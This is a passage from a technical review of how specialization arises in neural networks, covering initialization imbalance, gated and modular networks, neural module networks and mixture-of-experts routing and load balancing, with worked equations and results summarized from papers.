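A pathway's starting strength is only part of its head start. Two pathways can begin with the same product of weights and still learn at different speeds if one of them has most of its weight in the output layer. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, worked this out for two hidden neurons that learn one linear function. For a neuron with output weight h and input weights w, they define the imbalance

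λ = h² − (sum of the squared input weights)

With standardized inputs, the speed of learning depends on

k = √(4s² + λ²)

When s = 1, k is 2 for a balanced neuron and about 3.6 for one with λ = 3. With very small steps, λ stays constant throughout training, so a neuron that starts out imbalanced keeps this advantage.

Specialization is complete if one neuron finishes learning before the other gets going. Jarvis and colleagues call the moment a neuron finishes learning its hitting time, and the moment it gets going its escaping time. As the faster neuron reduces the error, the slower neuron's escaping time gets later, and it may never escape. Their phase diagram plots the imbalance of the slower neuron against that of the faster one, and colors each point by how close the slower neuron came to escaping. Where the faster neuron is much more imbalanced, it does all the learning. Raising the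 slower neuron's imbalance moves the network across a fairly sharp boundary into a region where both learn. Jarvis and colleagues considered only neurons with more weight on the output side, since heavy input weights push a network toward learning with nearly fixed features.

A second set of phase diagrams covers nonlinear networks. A network with two hidden neurons learned to imitate a network with one, so it could either use one neuron and ignore the other or use both for the same job. Earlier research had found that networks with sigmoidal (S-shaped) neurons specialize and ReLU networks do not, but Jarvis and colleagues obtained the opposite result for each type by choosing the initial weights. Asymmetry between the two initial output weights mattered most, though the overall scale of the weights also mattered.

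They also tried the idea on a larger network that compresses images of simple 3D shapes into a few numbers. When they made the initial weights smaller in the encoder's early layers and correspondingly larger in its last layer, individual numbers corresponded more closely to individual properties of the image. The initial weights had changed how the network divided the work, but the reconstruction error hardly changed.

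### Learned gates and blocked training data

Fixed gates leave out a difficulty that any router faces, which is that a component gets better at a task by receiving it, and a good router sends the task to a component that is already good at it. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, analyzed a small network that learns both at once. Its output is

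y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and c₁ and c₂ are gates, each a single number that changes by gradient descent. Two tasks alternate in blocks, and the network receives no signal about which task is current. Unlike the router in a mixture of experts, these gates don't read the input, so they can respond to a task only if it lasts for a while.

In the first few blocks, both matrices relearned the current task after every switch. Later each matrix settled on one task, and a switch mainly changed the gates. A feedback loop explains the transition. Suppose W₁ fits task A slightly better than W₂ does. While A is current, the error raises c₁ more than c₂, and the larger gate gives W₁ a larger share of the learning on A. When task B begins, W₁'s output is wrong, so the error lowers c₁, and a small c₁ protects what W₁ has learned about A.

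The loop needed two constraints on the gates. One was a penalty that kept them nonnegative and their total close to 1, so that raising one lowered the other. The penalty does not itself favor specialization, because two gates at 0.5 satisfy it perfectly. The other was that the gates had to change faster than the weights. If τ_c and τ_w are the timescales of gates and weights, and specialization starts at 1, its value halfway through a switch, when the gates are equal, is

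√(1 − τ_c/(2τ_w))

With the main simulation's timescales, 0.03 for the gates and 1.3 for the weights, this value is 0.99. If gates and weights changed equally fast, it would be 0.71, and the matrices would lose much of their specialization before the gates could protect it. In the simulations, a network without the penalty or the faster gates kept relearning both tasks.

Longer blocks produced more specialization even when the total training time stayed the same. A long block of B did not undo what a long block of A did, because the gates shut off the matrix for A before B had changed it much. Sandbrink and colleagues got a similar division in an ordinary two-layer linear network when they gave the second layer the same penalty and a higher learning rate. The gates also came to follow the task when they placed the gated layer on top of a pretrained digit classifier that had to alternate between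 two ways of labeling digits.

Blocked data does not help by itself. In *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025), a network that learned three object-manipulation tasks one after another lost its skill at the earlier ones, and in all six possible orders it did worse than a network that alternated between the tasks. Networks usually train on large, shuffled datasets, in which no task lasts long enough for gates of this kind to adapt to it. When experts in such networks specialize, the cause must be something other than this feedback over time, such as a router that reads the input.

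### Predictions from quantities one can measure

The theory uses quantities that researchers can measure before training or set themselves. Some predict which component will learn a skill, and others mainly predict how one-sided the division will be.

| Quantity | Which component should get the skill | How one-sided the division should be |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the pattern in the data | The one that sees the stronger signal, if their inputs differ | More so for strong patterns, which grow further from the same start |
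| Initialization | The one with the greater starting strength or output-heavy imbalance | More so from small weights, if the components learn at different speeds |
| Depth | The shallower one | More so for deep components of equal depth, where chance picks the winner |
| Tasks sharing a pathway | The one that more of the trained tasks use | More so as training covers more combinations of tasks |

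When these factors favor different components, we can use the equations to weigh them against each other, as with the 22-fold head start. That calculation isn't practical in a large network, but the freezing experiment is. If freezing one component briefly early in training moves the skill to the other for good, and the same delay late in training does not, the two components were in a race to learn the skill. This seems to have happened in Shen and colleagues' small hybrids, where recurrence learned retrieval first and kept most of it.

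### What the linear theory leaves out

The most serious problem is the assumption of very small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that larger steps can undo a one-sided result. Gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the curvature of the loss, or its sharpness, is below 2/η. Otherwise each step overshoots by more than the last. For pathways of equal depth L with strengths w₁ and w₂, the sharpness at zero error is

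L · (w₁^(2 − 2/L) + w₂^(2 − 2/L))

For L = 4 and s = 1, the sharpness is 4 if one pathway does everything, so the largest stable step size is 0.5. If the pathways share the skill equally, the sharpness is about 2.8 and the largest stable step size is about 0.7. With a step size of 0.6, one pathway learns the skill faster, as usual, but the network can't settle on a solution where that pathway does everything. The error oscillates, which moves part of the skill to the other pathway until the solution is flat enough to be stable at that step size.

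Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in a small nonlinear network, and between pathways of three to seven layers, where the deeper pathway regained a share from the shallower one. With two layers, the formula gives the same sharpness for every split, so this effect would not change the 97/3 result. For deeper pathways, large steps favor flat solutions, which spread a skill over several components. This preference is separate from learning speed and the usual penalties.

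Finite steps and random sampling of examples also make predictions from initialization less reliable. *Get rich quick* (2024), which found that unbalanced initial weights can speed up feature learning, notes that both effects break the conservation laws behind such results. The imbalance λ then drifts from its starting value during training. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), noisy, finite steps can erase some of the structure that a network inherits from its initial weights. Adam, the type of optimizer that most language models use, complicates prediction further because it rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. A weak pathway therefore does not have to learn slowly, and an early lead may compound much less.

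In nonlinear networks, the competition between components may also start late. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) studies wide networks that learn to imitate another network, and finds that single neurons specialize only after the network as a whole has learned the linear and quadratic parts of the task. The weights have already changed a good deal by then, so measurements from the start of training may not reliably show which neuron is ahead.

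Every pathway in the basic linear model can represent the target perfectly, but real components often differ in how well they can perform a skill. If the faster component reaches only 90% accuracy, some error remains, and the slower one can still learn from it. The theory does not cover how much of the skill then moves to the slower component, because it assumes two equally able pathways.

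## Do similar modules divide a task along its natural lines?

Many tasks have parts that a person could name. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton hoped that simple networks would find such parts by competing for training examples. Their system had several experts and a gating network that set each expert's weight. When trained to tell vowels apart, the experts split the task, as the researchers had hoped, into subtasks that a very simple network could solve.

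This result depended on the loss. Suppose two experts with outputs o₁ and o₂ receive gate weights p₁ and p₂, and the target is t. If one blends the outputs and then measures the error, the loss is

(t − p₁o₁ − p₂o₂)²

Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert with the target separately:

p₁(t − o₁)² + p₂(t − o₂)²

Suppose the target is 10, the two experts output 8 and 12, and both gate weights are 0.5. The blend is 10, so the upper loss is zero and neither expert changes. The lower loss is 4, and each expert can reduce it only by moving its own output closer to 10. The preferred version takes the logarithm of a similar sum, so the expert that already fits an example best learns the most from it. Mixtures of experts in today's language models blend their experts' outputs, so the vowel result is weaker evidence about them than it may seem.

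### Two modules and two digits

The two-digit task from Béna and Goodman's earlier work has an obvious dividing line, with one digit for each module to recognize and one bit for it to pass on. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested how separate the modules must be before they divide the work this way. They used modules of 25 neurons and varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually exist. A standard measure of structural separation is then

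Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and 0.5 when the modules have no connections between them. Even networks with Q above 0.4 specialized only weakly. Three different measures agreed on this: probing each module for each digit, ablating a module, and checking how similar a module's activity stayed when only one digit changed. All three rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum.

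Even at Q = 0.4, the modules keep about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction (p = 11%), which is a lot of bandwidth for a one-bit message. In Béna and Goodman's earlier experiment, with 100 neurons per module, two of the three measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, a level that still leaves about 100 connections each way.

Several other conditions mattered:

- **The data.** Specialization disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, since knowing one then largely gives away the other. It was stronger when the modules read letters from two separate sets.
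- **Resources.** Smaller modules and fewer connections both increased specialization.
- **Inputs.** If both modules saw both digits, specialization was much weaker. It appeared mainly when the modules became so small that one alone could not recognize both digits.
- **Outputs.** A shared output layer increased specialization, and so did a narrow bottleneck before the output. When each module had its own output and the more confident one decided, one module often made all the decisions and learned both digits.

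In that last case the other module supplies context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably a specialization too, although their measures don't capture it. The division just isn't the one the designers had in mind. With shared inputs, the modules divided the digits when neither could do the whole job, and efficiency had little to do with it.

Specialization also changed over the several time steps a network took to process a single input. In densely connected networks, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. While only one digit had appeared, both modules specialized in that digit. A probe applied only at the last step could therefore miss an earlier division of labor.

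### Known rules and learned routing

The two-digit network has no router, because its wiring determines what each module sees. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied networks that also have to learn which module should handle which input. They generated the data from known rules, so they knew the correct division in advance. In the simplest version, each example contains two random numbers and a label c for one of R equally common rules, and the correct output is

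α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

with different constants α and β for each rule. The modular networks had exactly as many modules as there were rules. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | What sets each module's share of the output |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since there is one large network |
| Modular | Scores that the modules compute from the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | A router that sees only the rule label |
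| GT-Modular | The rule label directly, with one module per rule |

The experiments covered about 20,000 models with 2 to 32 rules, in five sizes, and with feedforward, attention and recurrent modules. Perfect routing usually gave the best results and the fastest learning, and its advantage grew with the number of rules. Learned routing beat the monolithic networks by only a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic networks were sometimes better. Learned routing produced more specialization than random routing, but it fell far short of one module per rule, and the gap widened as rules were added. Hiding the numbers from the router, so that it could use only the relevant information, helped a little.

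This is a serious problem for the efficiency argument. A modular network with learned routing can represent the perfect division, and when there are many rules, that division has a lower prediction error, which training directly reduces. Gradient descent still did not reach it. Mittal and colleagues used generic training settings and did not tune them for each design, so better settings might close part of the gap. Their networks also blend the modules' outputs before measuring the error, the arrangement that Jacobs and colleagues had moved away from.

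### Module collapse

Part of the shortfall comes from module collapse, in which a few modules take all the work and the rest go unused. In one of Mittal and colleagues' examples, one module never activates and another covers two rules. They measure the neglect of the least-used module as

1 − R · (share of the work that this module does)

With four rules, each module should do 25% of the work. If the least-used module does 5%, the score is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8. Random routing scores 0 because it uses all modules equally, but it produces no specialization, so one needs to measure specialization as well as this score.

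Researchers usually explain collapse as a race that the router makes worse, because it sends more examples to whichever module improved first. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use. Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, changed the training procedure instead:

1. Give every training example a random choice of modules, and store that choice.
2. For a batch of examples, let the router propose a few alternatives. Keep whichever choice, including the stored one, scores best on the product of two probabilities: the one that these modules give the correct answer, and the one that the router gives this choice.
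3. Hold the choices fixed and take many gradient steps. The modules learn the examples assigned to them, and the router learns to predict the stored choices.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The random start gives every module something to learn, and the many steps between reassignments give a module time to become good at its examples before the router moves them elsewhere. Kirsch and colleagues found that training collapsed if they took too few of these steps, and that collapsed networks fit the data worse. The collapse was therefore a failure of optimization, since a better solution existed.

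On a toy problem that mixed two different linear transformations, two modules learned one transformation each. The researchers then trained recurrent networks on Penn Treebank, a text collection of about 0.9 million words, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A network that picked one of 15 modules for each word reached 230, compared with 247 for a network with a single fixed module. The same 15-module network reached 241 when trained with REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method, and 423 with noisy top-k routing, a common method for mixtures of experts. But picking three of the 15 modules gave 246, which was worse than the 241 reached with three fixed modules. In image classification, modules improved accuracy on the training set but not on new images, because the router overfitted.

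Some of the language modules specialized in recognizable contexts, such as numbers, the start of a sentence, or the word "the". These contexts are real regularities of English, but they are narrow and depend mostly on the word the network has just read. Few people would have listed them as the natural parts of predicting text.

### A module that sees too much

Even perfect assignment may not be enough if a module receives information from outside its part of the task. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem in linear networks. Its basic example has eight objects, each large or small, red or blue, and square or circular. Each object also has its own label, an input active only for that object. The network must produce some outputs that depend on the three features and others that are unique to each object.

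Jarvis and colleagues call a solution systematic when the network uses only the features for the feature-based outputs. Such a network can learn those outputs from few examples. Three randomly chosen objects are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. A network that relies on the labels has to see all eight objects.

Gradient descent mixes the two. For example, one output of a single layer might need to repeat the color input, coded as +1 or −1. If all weights start at zero, the color weight grows eight times as fast as each label weight, because the color input is active in all eight examples and each label in only one. When the error reaches zero, color supplies 8/9 of the output and the label supplies 1/9, so an object with a new label gets only 8/9 of the correct output.

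Jarvis and colleagues proved that networks without separate modules mix features and labels in this way for every dataset in the family they defined. Giving each kind of output its own hidden layer removed some of the mixing, but the feature-based outputs still depended on the labels as long as their module received labels as input. A module became fully systematic only when neither its inputs nor its outputs included anything specific to single objects.

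They then tested the idea on images of three handwritten digits side by side, which form a number from 0 to 999. The network had to name each digit separately and also identify the whole number using 1,000 separate outputs. In an ordinary convolutional network, the whole-number task interfered with the digit task. When they split the network into two halves, one for each task, the digit-by-digit answers generalized almost perfectly to new images, even though each half had only half the filters. The researchers chose this split themselves, and their analysis shows how exact it has to be but not how training could find it.

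### Specialization without reuse

A natural division would put different operations in different weights and reuse the same weights whenever an operation recurs. Csordás and colleagues used their weight masks to test for these two properties separately, and found much more separation than reuse.

To test specialization, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified the operation. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the first and last layers than in between, so the networks partly separated the operations. When they applied the addition mask to a feedforward network, it tended to add even if the input specified multiplication. A recurrent network tended to produce invalid answers in the same test, which suggests that the two operations were entangled.

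In the test of reuse, networks learned the same addition twice when each addition had its own inputs and outputs. The recurrent networks separated the two almost completely, since removing the weights for one addition reduced its accuracy to 2% and left the other at 100%. The result was similar when the experimenters presented the additions one after the other, so that a single circuit could have done both. In these networks, sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were the same. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because ordinary weights have to move data to the shared circuit and transform it at the same time.

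Scarce capacity also reduced duplication. In another experiment, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. After each task the researchers froze the weights it had used, but they relearned the first layer every time so that the later layers could be reused. New tasks mostly took over unused weights, and sharing began only when those ran out. This is what one would expect if an ordinary loss doesn't penalize the use of more parameters. It also fits the results from the two-digit networks, where small modules lacked the capacity for both of them to recognize both digits.

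### Charging for weights, competing for inputs

If scarcity helps, one can build it into the loss. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers and no modules to do five calculations at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives many weights to exactly zero. After training, they silenced weights one at a time and, for each calculation, kept only the most influential ones.

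Without the penalty, the weights selected for a calculation preserved it only partly. With a fairly strong penalty, a much smaller set preserved almost all of the accuracy on its own calculation and did worse on the others. A score for how far important weights serve a single calculation rose from 0.28 to 0.88 in the deepest hidden layer, while the first layer remained largely shared. A penalty on squared weights, similar to ordinary weight decay, produced larger sets and less specialization, since it shrinks weights without removing them. The type of penalty therefore affects specialization, as the efficiency argument requires. However, each calculation had its own output units, so the specialization close to the output may partly reflect where the outputs were, as in Csordás and colleagues' experiments.

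*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* describes a method that makes groups of neurons compete for inputs. It splits a layer into groups (four, for example), keeps the group that responds most strongly to an image, and silences the rest. One added loss term rewards a clear winner for each image, and another rewards equal use of the groups across a batch, which prevents collapse. Neither term uses the image's class. The groups can also compete for capacity, because their widths can change while the total width stays fixed.

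On 100 classes of photographs, these networks reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for ordinary ones. Knowing which of the four groups won gave about 0.65 nats of information about the class, out of a maximum of about 1.39, compared with 0.04 in ordinary networks. Competition for capacity contributed to this, since the figure was about 0.41 nats with fixed widths. Related classes went to the same group about three times as often as chance would predict. The loss terms required the groups to differ, but the grouping of classes emerged from training.

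The ablation results are more mixed. In the second fully connected layer, removing a group reduced accuracy on its own classes by 11.0 percentage points more than on other classes, but the gap was almost as large in an ordinary network, at 10.6 points. In the third layer, the gap was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in an ordinary network. A group's activity can therefore reveal a lot about the class even when the group is not much more necessary for that class than an arbitrary block of neurons.

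Silencing the other groups during training also mattered. When all groups stayed active, the winning group still matched the image's class to some extent, but the networks performed much worse if only that group remained at test time, because the groups had learned to rely on each other.

### Modules named "find" and "count"

In a neural module network, designers give modules names and combine them into a program for each question. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, selects the black ones, counts both sets and checks whether the numbers are equal. Each name describes what the designers intend a module to do, but end-to-end training scores only the final answer.

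Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules do the jobs they are named for. They supplied the correct program for every sentence and trained the network to judge whether the sentence described a pair of images. They compared what each module selected with boxes experts had drawn on 536 examples. They scored the match using F1, which combines the fraction of selected boxes that are correct with the fraction of correct boxes the module selected. The best possible score was 0.89, because the object detector did not propose a suitable box for everything.

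With the most flexible version of "count", the network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a comparable model without named modules (71.7%), but its modules scored only 0.11. This version of "count" received the image's visual features, so it could do the job of "find" itself. In one example, "find" assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and "count" still returned the right number.

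"Find" can also do the filtering meant for "filter". The network represents each word by a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so the vector for "car" in "red car" may already include the color. In another example, "find" selected none of the llamas in a picture. The sentence also contained the word "eating", and the researchers suspect the module was looking for llamas that were eating.

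Programs also specify how modules connect, and Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) asked in *Systematic Generalization* whether training could discover those connections too. Their questions were about spatial relations between letters or digits in an image, such as whether one was to the left of another. The training questions paired each first object with only k of the 35 possible second objects, and the test questions used the remaining pairs. Modules can be connected in a tree, where two modules each process one object word and a third combines their results, or in a chain, where they work one after another.

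Networks with a fixed tree layout were nearly perfect even when k was 1, whereas chains barely beat guessing. Chains had no trouble when training covered all pairs, so they were able to do the task. (The comparison with general-purpose networks, which did worse than trees, is less fair. As *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) points out about similar tests, module networks receive the right program in advance.)

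Bahdanau and colleagues then made the choice between the two layouts learnable and tested this with two kinds of module. In "Residual" modules, the question word sets all the weights. In "Find" modules, it only rescales shared filters. The table shows averages over five runs with k = 1.

| Module | Initial probability of a tree | Final probability of a tree | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 10% | 8% | 31.9% |
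| Residual | 50% | 56% | 1.6% |
| Residual | 90% | 96% | 0.2% |
| Find | 10% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Find | 50% | 94% | 0.8% |
| Find | 90% | 100% | 0.4% |

The outcome depended mostly on the starting point. More complex questions would have far more than two possible layouts, so even a 10% initial probability for the right one would be lucky.

In another experiment, they fixed the tree and let each module learn which words of the question to use. With one partner per object, the average error was 27%. With two partners, nine of ten runs were nearly perfect, and with 18 partners all of them were. When each object has only one partner, the first object word in a question determines the second, so training puts little pressure on the modules to attend to different words. Correlated digits also blurred the division in Béna and Goodman's networks, as did object labels in Jarvis and colleagues' analysis.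 But with two partners, many networks generalized well even though their modules still mixed the object words.

### A planner and a worker

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Sapient Intelligence presented in 2025, has two recurrent modules. The slow, high-level module is supposed to plan, and the fast, low-level one to work out the details. With only 27 million parameters, the model did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

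*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), by the ARC Prize Foundation, replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, and accuracy stayed within about five percentage points of the original's. Repeatedly feeding the model's answer back into it for refinement made a much larger difference. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau used one tiny network for both roles in a similar model. It solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 82% for a version with two networks. If a single network does about as well or better, the model's success is no evidence that one module plans and the other carries out the plan, though these ablations don't show what each module of the original learned.

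### Making names and functions agree

Subramanian and colleagues made the modules behave more as their names suggest, mainly by limiting what "count" could do and training "find" and "filter" directly.

| Version of the network | Accuracy | Agreement with named jobs (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible "count" | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" as a plain sum | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Lightweight "count" | 69.6% | 0.28 |
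| Lightweight "count", words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Lightweight "count", pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Lightweight "count", both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The plain sum adds up the probabilities from the other modules. It has no parameters and doesn't receive the image, so "find" or "filter" has to detect the dogs. This limit makes the wrong arrangement infeasible without making the right one easier to learn. One drawback is that twenty boxes with a 5% probability each add up to a count of one dog. The lightweight version uses fewer than 300 parameters to discount overlapping and improbable boxes.

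The researchers pretrained the modules on simple questions about whether an object exists and on labels for the boxes that "find" and "filter" should select. They also removed context by blanking out the words a module was not supposed to use. With both changes, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.52 for "find" and from 0.20 to 0.41 for "filter". It fell from 0.27 to 0.21 for "relocate", which often deals with very small objects. Even the best version scored far below the 0.89 that was possible.

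Subramanian and colleagues also tested a network that answers questions about written passages, and measured how far each module's selection was from the correct words (lower is better). Directly supervising some intermediate results improved this measure from 11.2 to 6.5 without reducing the quality of the answers. In a version trained without example programs, they added a module that could answer straight from the passage. This module improved the answers slightly but worsened the measure from 6.9 to 9.5. Whenever the network used this shortcut, the named modules received no training.

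Leaving out a needed module also caused problems. Without a module for picking the largest number, for example, "find" has to select only the longest touchdown when a question asks about it, even though its job is to select all touchdowns.

Modules that did their named jobs did not always generalize better. On images, the network whose modules were least faithful to their named jobs tended to do best on longer programs and new combinations of modules. On text, the researchers trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the F1 score of the answers in this test from 32.3 to 78.3.

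## What decides which expert receives which tokens?

In a mixture of experts, the router chooses separately for each token in each layer that has experts. The experts in a layer usually start out alike except for their random weights, so differences in efficiency can't determine at first which expert gets a given kind of token, though they might once the experts diverge.

### One token through the router

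A token reaches the layer as a hidden state, a list of numbers that earlier layers computed from the token and its context. For each expert, the router has a list of the same length, called a row. To score an expert, the router multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in that expert's row and adds up the products.

Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) and the rows for three experts are (0.5, 0.2), (0.1, 0.6) and (−0.3, 0.4). The scores are then 1.2, 0.8 and −0.2. A router that picks two experts keeps the first two. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns 1.2 and 0.8 into weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The layer outputs

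0.6 · E₁(x) + 0.4 · E₂(x)

and expert 3 does no computation. Real layers are larger. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trained a language model with a billion parameters whose hidden states have 1,024 numbers and whose routers pick 6 of 64 experts.

### Selected experts improve

Ahrac and colleagues also worked out how a single token changes the weights. The gradients on the selected expert's router row and on each row of its input weights are all multiples of the token's hidden state. If the expert helped, its router row moves toward the hidden state, so similar tokens get a higher score next time. The expert meanwhile learns to process such tokens. Experts the router did not select learn nothing from the token.

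A slight initial preference can therefore grow. Suppose a router picks one of three experts for each token, and the layer should output 1 for a certain kind of token. Each expert initially outputs 0.5. The router's initial scores are 0.1, 0 and 0, so a softmax over all three gives expert 1 a weight of 0.36 and the others 0.32 each. The layer outputs the chosen expert's output multiplied by its weight. The table shows gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.5.

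| Tokens seen | Expert 1's weight | Expert 1's output | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 1.17 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.55 | 0.87 |

Expert 1 is selected every time, and its lead in score grows from 0.1 to 0.94. If expert 2 had started with an output of 3, selecting it would have produced 0.32 × 3, or about 0.97, on the first token. But every number in the table would be the same, because no gradient depends on what expert 2 would have produced. The loop can break if the selected expert makes the result worse. If expert 1 had started with an output of −0.5, its score would have fallen, and another expert could have been selected.

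*VER* (2025), a paper on a vision model for robots, reports this problem in practice. Early in training, random fluctuations concentrated the router on an essentially arbitrary set of experts that depended on the random seed. The experts can also diverge before the router does. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a regression task with separate clusters of data, where the experts and router are trained in alternating phases. Small differences in the experts' initial random weights determined which cluster each expert began to learn, and the router then learned to send each cluster to the experts that were already better at it.

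An expert that falls behind recovers slowly. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied routers that blend all experts by their softmax weights. When one of two experts has a steady advantage but a tiny starting weight, the time it needs to reach a given weight is inversely proportional to that starting weight. Starting at 0.1% takes about ten times as long as starting at 1%. They also proved that, in a simplified model where all experts learn a common target, every expert ends up with some positive weight, because the router stops changing once the error is gone.

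### Keeping every expert in use

Engineers have two reasons to prevent such concentration. Experts that receive few tokens waste parameters, and large models spread their experts over many processors, so one overloaded expert delays the rest. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss,

L = N · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where fᵢ is the fraction of selections that go to expert i and Pᵢ is its average softmax weight over all experts. With three equally used experts, L is 1. In the last row of the table, expert 1 gets every token with a weight of 0.56, so L is 3 × 0.56 = 1.68. Training treats fᵢ as a constant and lowers L by reducing the weights of the busiest experts.

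A newer method leaves the loss unchanged and adds a bias to each expert's score. After each step, the bias goes down by a small fixed amount if the expert received more tokens than average and up by the same amount if it received fewer. The biases affect which experts the router selects but not how much weight their outputs get. If the amount is 0.001 and the scores don't otherwise change, it takes about 470 steps to cancel expert 1's lead of 0.94. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that combines this method with a slight balancing loss within each sequence.

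Neither method accounts for how well an expert handles a token. Balance may not matter much for accuracy in small models. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) trained a small model that routed whole sequences to experts. Without a balancing loss, a few experts dominated the routing in the early and late layers, but perplexity was nearly the same (10.674 without the loss and 10.667 with it).

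### How much text to balance over

The effect of a balancing loss depends on how much text it covers. Large training runs split each batch among many processors, and most software computes the loss separately for each small part, or micro-batch, which may hold only a few sequences. If those sequences all contain computer code, the loss pushes the router to spread code evenly over all experts, so no expert can specialize in it.

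Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, had the processors share their counts of how often each expert was selected, so the loss required balance only across a much larger and more varied set of sequences.

| Model size (parameters) | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6 |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5 |
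| 15 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0 |
| 15 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8 |
| 43 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0 |
| 43 billion | 128 | 5.779 | 57.3 |

With balancing over micro-batches, experts were used about equally often for every subject. With balancing over the whole batch, some experts became much more active on mathematics or code. A control experiment ruled out the larger sample's less noisy count as the main cause of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues computed the balancing loss on a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch, and the smallest model reached a perplexity of 8.041, almost as good as with the full count. Weakening the micro-batch loss hardly helped, with a perplexity of 8.154 at half strength.

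The timing of wide balancing also matters. In longer runs of 100,000 steps, the smallest model reached a perplexity of 7.199 with wide balancing from the start and 7.383 with narrow balancing throughout. Switching from narrow to wide after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, and switching after 50,000 steps gave 7.322. Even the early switch recovered only about half of the difference. Many routing choices are apparently settled in the first tenth of training, which is consistent with the feedback loop.

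The wider balance slowed training of the largest model by 5.8%, mostly because the load was less even at any given moment. Adding a very weak micro-batch loss reduced the slowdown to 2.6%.

### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialization comes from the geometry of the hidden states and not from the routing architecture. Their first proposition starts from the fact that the router is linear. If P is the matrix of router rows, the scores of two tokens with hidden states h₁ and h₂ differ by P(h₁ − h₂). Wang and colleagues split this difference in two. Let Π keep only the directions in which hidden states vary most. Then

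‖P(h₁ − h₂)‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + remainder

where ‖ ‖ stands for length, or for a matrix the most by which it can stretch a vector. The remainder covers the directions that Π drops, and it is small if hidden states vary little in them. Two tokens that are close in the main directions must then get similar scores.

Tokens that differ greatly can still go to the same experts. With hidden states of 1,024 numbers and only 64 scores, a hidden state can change in at least 960 independent directions without affecting any score.

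The second proposition concerns load balancing. Suppose every hidden state is a shared part μ plus a part that varies between tokens and averages zero. If μ contributes 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 to the three experts' scores, expert 1 has an advantage on every token. When scores are small, each expert's average weight is roughly 1/3 plus a third of the distance between its contribution from μ and the mean contribution of 0.5, which gives 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27. A balancing loss is lowest when μ contributes equally to all three scores, for example 0.5 each. Softmax ignores a constant added to every score, so only the differences between tokens then affect routing. The proof assumes small scores and a router trained only for balance. In real training, where the model also learns to predict text, Wang and colleagues expect the router to weaken shared directions but not ignore them.

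They checked the first proposition in the middle layers of five pretrained models, using all pairs of tokens from 16 web texts. In every model, tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, while tokens with dissimilar hidden states had either similar or different scores. They also compared whole sequences, using 100 web texts and 100 mathematical texts, and found the same pattern.

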